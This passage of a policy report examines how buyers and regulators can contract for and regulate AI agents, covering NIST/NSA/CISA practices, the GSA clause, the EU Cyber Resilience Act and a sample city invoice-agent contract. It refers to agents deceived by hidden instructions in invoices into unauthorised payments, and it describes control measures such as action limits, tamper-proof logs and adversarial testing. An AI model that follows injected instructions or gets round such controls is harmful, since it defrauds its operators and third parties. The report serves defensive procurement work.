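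NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) comes closest to a checklist. Its ten voluntary practices include limiting an agent's access to what its task requires, routing its network traffic through a monitored gateway, building a way to stop it quickly, and telling affected outsiders and the government about incidents. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for companies that train or test very capable agents, though deployers may use them too.

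NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed, and they count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. Under this definition, the break-in at Hugging Face would be a control incident, but the furniture maker's loss to the false invoice would be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. A buyer who used only this definition would miss that loss, so a contract should require notice of both kinds of incident.

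### The American government's buying clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the American government, went further and wrote binding terms. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and covers agents and chatbots that the government buys and that handle its data. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours and collect attestations from its subcontractors. The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, a concession the furniture maker could not get.

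Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, adds that the government may run automated tests of the model for safety and other properties, and may stop using it at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a material change that weakens the model's safeguards or performance. The right to test is the most valuable of these terms because it lets the party that relies on the product check it, as under the Orange Book. But it has no effect until an agency pays people to run the tests.

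The requirement to give notice of changes is weaker. A vendor can change the model on Monday and tell its customer the following Monday, and an agent that handles 2,000 invoices each weekday would have processed 10,000 by then. The vendor also decides whether its change weakened anything, which it may not know without retesting. The clause is mainly about safeguarding government data, so it seems to restrict where that data goes more than what an agent may do with it. GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking.

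### Allied guidance as a source of contract terms

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggests that firms consult it when they choose agents, and some of its advice would fit into a contract almost unchanged. It includes recommendations that a buyer can test: each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, no agent should be able to change its own privileges or write to the logs, and people, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

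Other items, such as "robust input validation", are too vague to enforce, because the vendor and customer could disagree about what counts as robust. The agencies also write that the limits of current tests can make it "nearly impossible" to reliably validate an agent's security, so following the guidance does not prove that an agent is secure.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Purchasing rules protect the buyer who writes them and protect other customers only incidentally. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds every company that sells a covered product in the EU, so it also protects customers with no bargaining power. It covers most software and hardware that can connect to a network, including the remote services a product needs to function. It would normally cover an agent that customers install on their computers, along with the servers the agent depends on, but it may not cover an agent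 that runs only on the vendor's website. The Act also excludes free software that nobody supplies commercially, so much of OpenClaw could be exempt.

Manufacturers must assess the risks of a product, ship it with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws, protect it against unauthorised access, and record relevant activity. They must list its main components and supply free security updates, generally for at least five years. A product must also minimise its harm to the availability of other people's services, which addresses Varian's old problem of the computers used to attack Amazon.

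| Date in the Act | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 11 June 2026 | Rules on the bodies that will assess products |
| 11 September 2026 | Duties to report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | All remaining requirements |

A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. For severe incidents, the first two deadlines are the same and the final report is due a month after the second notice. Breaking the main requirements can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

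Taken literally, the rule about known exploitable flaws would ban every agent that reads outside material, because no vendor can fully prevent prompt injection. But the Act ties its requirements to the manufacturer's risk assessment, and regulators will probably accept vendors that limit the damage instead. How much they must limit it will depend on technical standards, which so far barely cover agents.

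Most manufacturers will also assess their own products. Those assessments could be wrong, as MORSECORP's score was, though the Act carries large fines. The Act regulates the product, not how a customer uses it. A vendor could sell an agent with safe defaults, and the furniture maker could still let it edit bank details. A purchasing rule that covers the finished installation can prevent that, so the two approaches work better together.

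### A sample contract requirement

The table gives terms a city could put in a contract for an agent that handles its suppliers' invoices. The numbers are illustrative, and a lawyer would need to add definitions and penalties.

| Subject | Requirement | Can the city verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The agent has its own account. It cannot change bank details, change its own permissions, pay more than $10,000 or email a new recipient unless a named employee approves. | Yes, by trying each forbidden action |
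| Logs | The vendor records every document the agent reads and every action it takes, keeps the records for 12 months where the agent cannot alter them, and supplies copies within a day. | Mostly, by comparing them with bank and email records |
| Attack testing | Before launch and every three months, testers chosen by the city make at least 300 varied attempts to cause a forbidden action, and may adapt after each failure. Any success means a repair and a new test. | It can verify the test, but not that the agent will resist the next attack |
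| Updates | The vendor gives 14 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or the default permissions, and the city's testers repeat the test before the change. Urgent security repairs may go first, with a test within seven days. | Partly, because a hosted model can change without visible signs |
| Incidents | The vendor reports any suspected unauthorised action or stolen credential within 72 hours, including incidents at other customers with the same version. | Rarely, unless the incident shows up somewhere else |

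The first requirement is the strongest because it does not depend on how the model behaves. The city can block changes to bank details in its own payment system, so a deceived agent will fail to make them. The rule about new recipients protects potential victims like the hotel that paid a false invoice. A city has some reason to pay for that protection because it answers to voters, who may be among the victims.

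The test of 300 attack attempts is better for rejecting bad agents than for showing that an agent is good. If the attempts are independent, an agent that fails one in 100 attempts would pass the test only about 5% of the time, but an agent that fails one in 1,000 would pass about 74% of the time.

The city could check for unannounced updates by sending the agent the same harmless tasks every week and looking for sudden changes in its answers. This will miss some updates and raise some false alarms. To learn about incidents, the city depends mostly on the vendor's honesty, so the contract needs a heavy penalty for concealing them.

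### Do standards date too quickly?

CMMC shows that procurement standards can fall out of date. Contractors have to meet the second revision of NIST's requirements, although NIST published a third in May 2024. Agents change much faster than office networks, so a list of approved filters could be useless within a year. A rule that specifies a result lasts longer. "The agent cannot change bank details without approval" will still make sense when today's models are gone, whichever technique the vendor uses to comply. Rules on testing can also let testers choose the attacks and update them every quarter.

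### Do they favour large vendors?

Procurement standards usually burden small firms more than large ones, because the cost of proving compliance rises much more slowly than a firm's sales. The Pentagon estimated that a CMMC assessment would cost a small contractor about $105,000 over three years, not counting the security itself. That is 3.5% of yearly revenue for a company with sales of $1 million and a negligible share for one with sales of $1 billion. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, asked GSA for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens (PSC, 2026).

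Large companies also have the resources to shape the rules. Pillsbury, another law firm, advised institutions to engage early with NIST's work on agents, before it influences procurement requirements. But large vendors don't always ask for rules that shut out cheaper rivals. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir objected that GSA's draft might exclude open-source AI. The final clause relaxed the rules on foreign control for fully open models, but not for models whose makers publish only the trained parameters.

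A buyer can reduce large vendors' advantage by paying for the security tests itself. If a city spends $50,000 on testing each of three finalists, a start-up with a secure agent can compete without having to raise that money. Several cities could share the results, as long as they use the same version of the agent and give it similar permissions. It would also help to match the requirements to what the agent is allowed to do, because a vendor whose agent only reads a public timetable shouldn't need an audit designed for one that moves money.

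### Do they reward paperwork?

Vought complained that the attestation form put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Procurement standards for agents could do the same, and more easily, because a vendor can write a convincing policy on prompt injection in an afternoon. If buyers accept the policy as proof of security, vendors that put their money into writing policies will win contracts from those that invest in engineering.

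Cancelling the paperwork does not make vendors do the engineering, though. The city could instead give weight only to documents that help someone run a test. A list of the agent's permissions would count, because the testers can try each one, and so would a list of components, because the city can search it when somebody finds a flaw. A signed statement that the vendor takes security seriously would not count. The city could also hold back a tenth of each year's fee until the agent has passed all four quarterly tests, so that the vendor still has something to lose after winning the contract.
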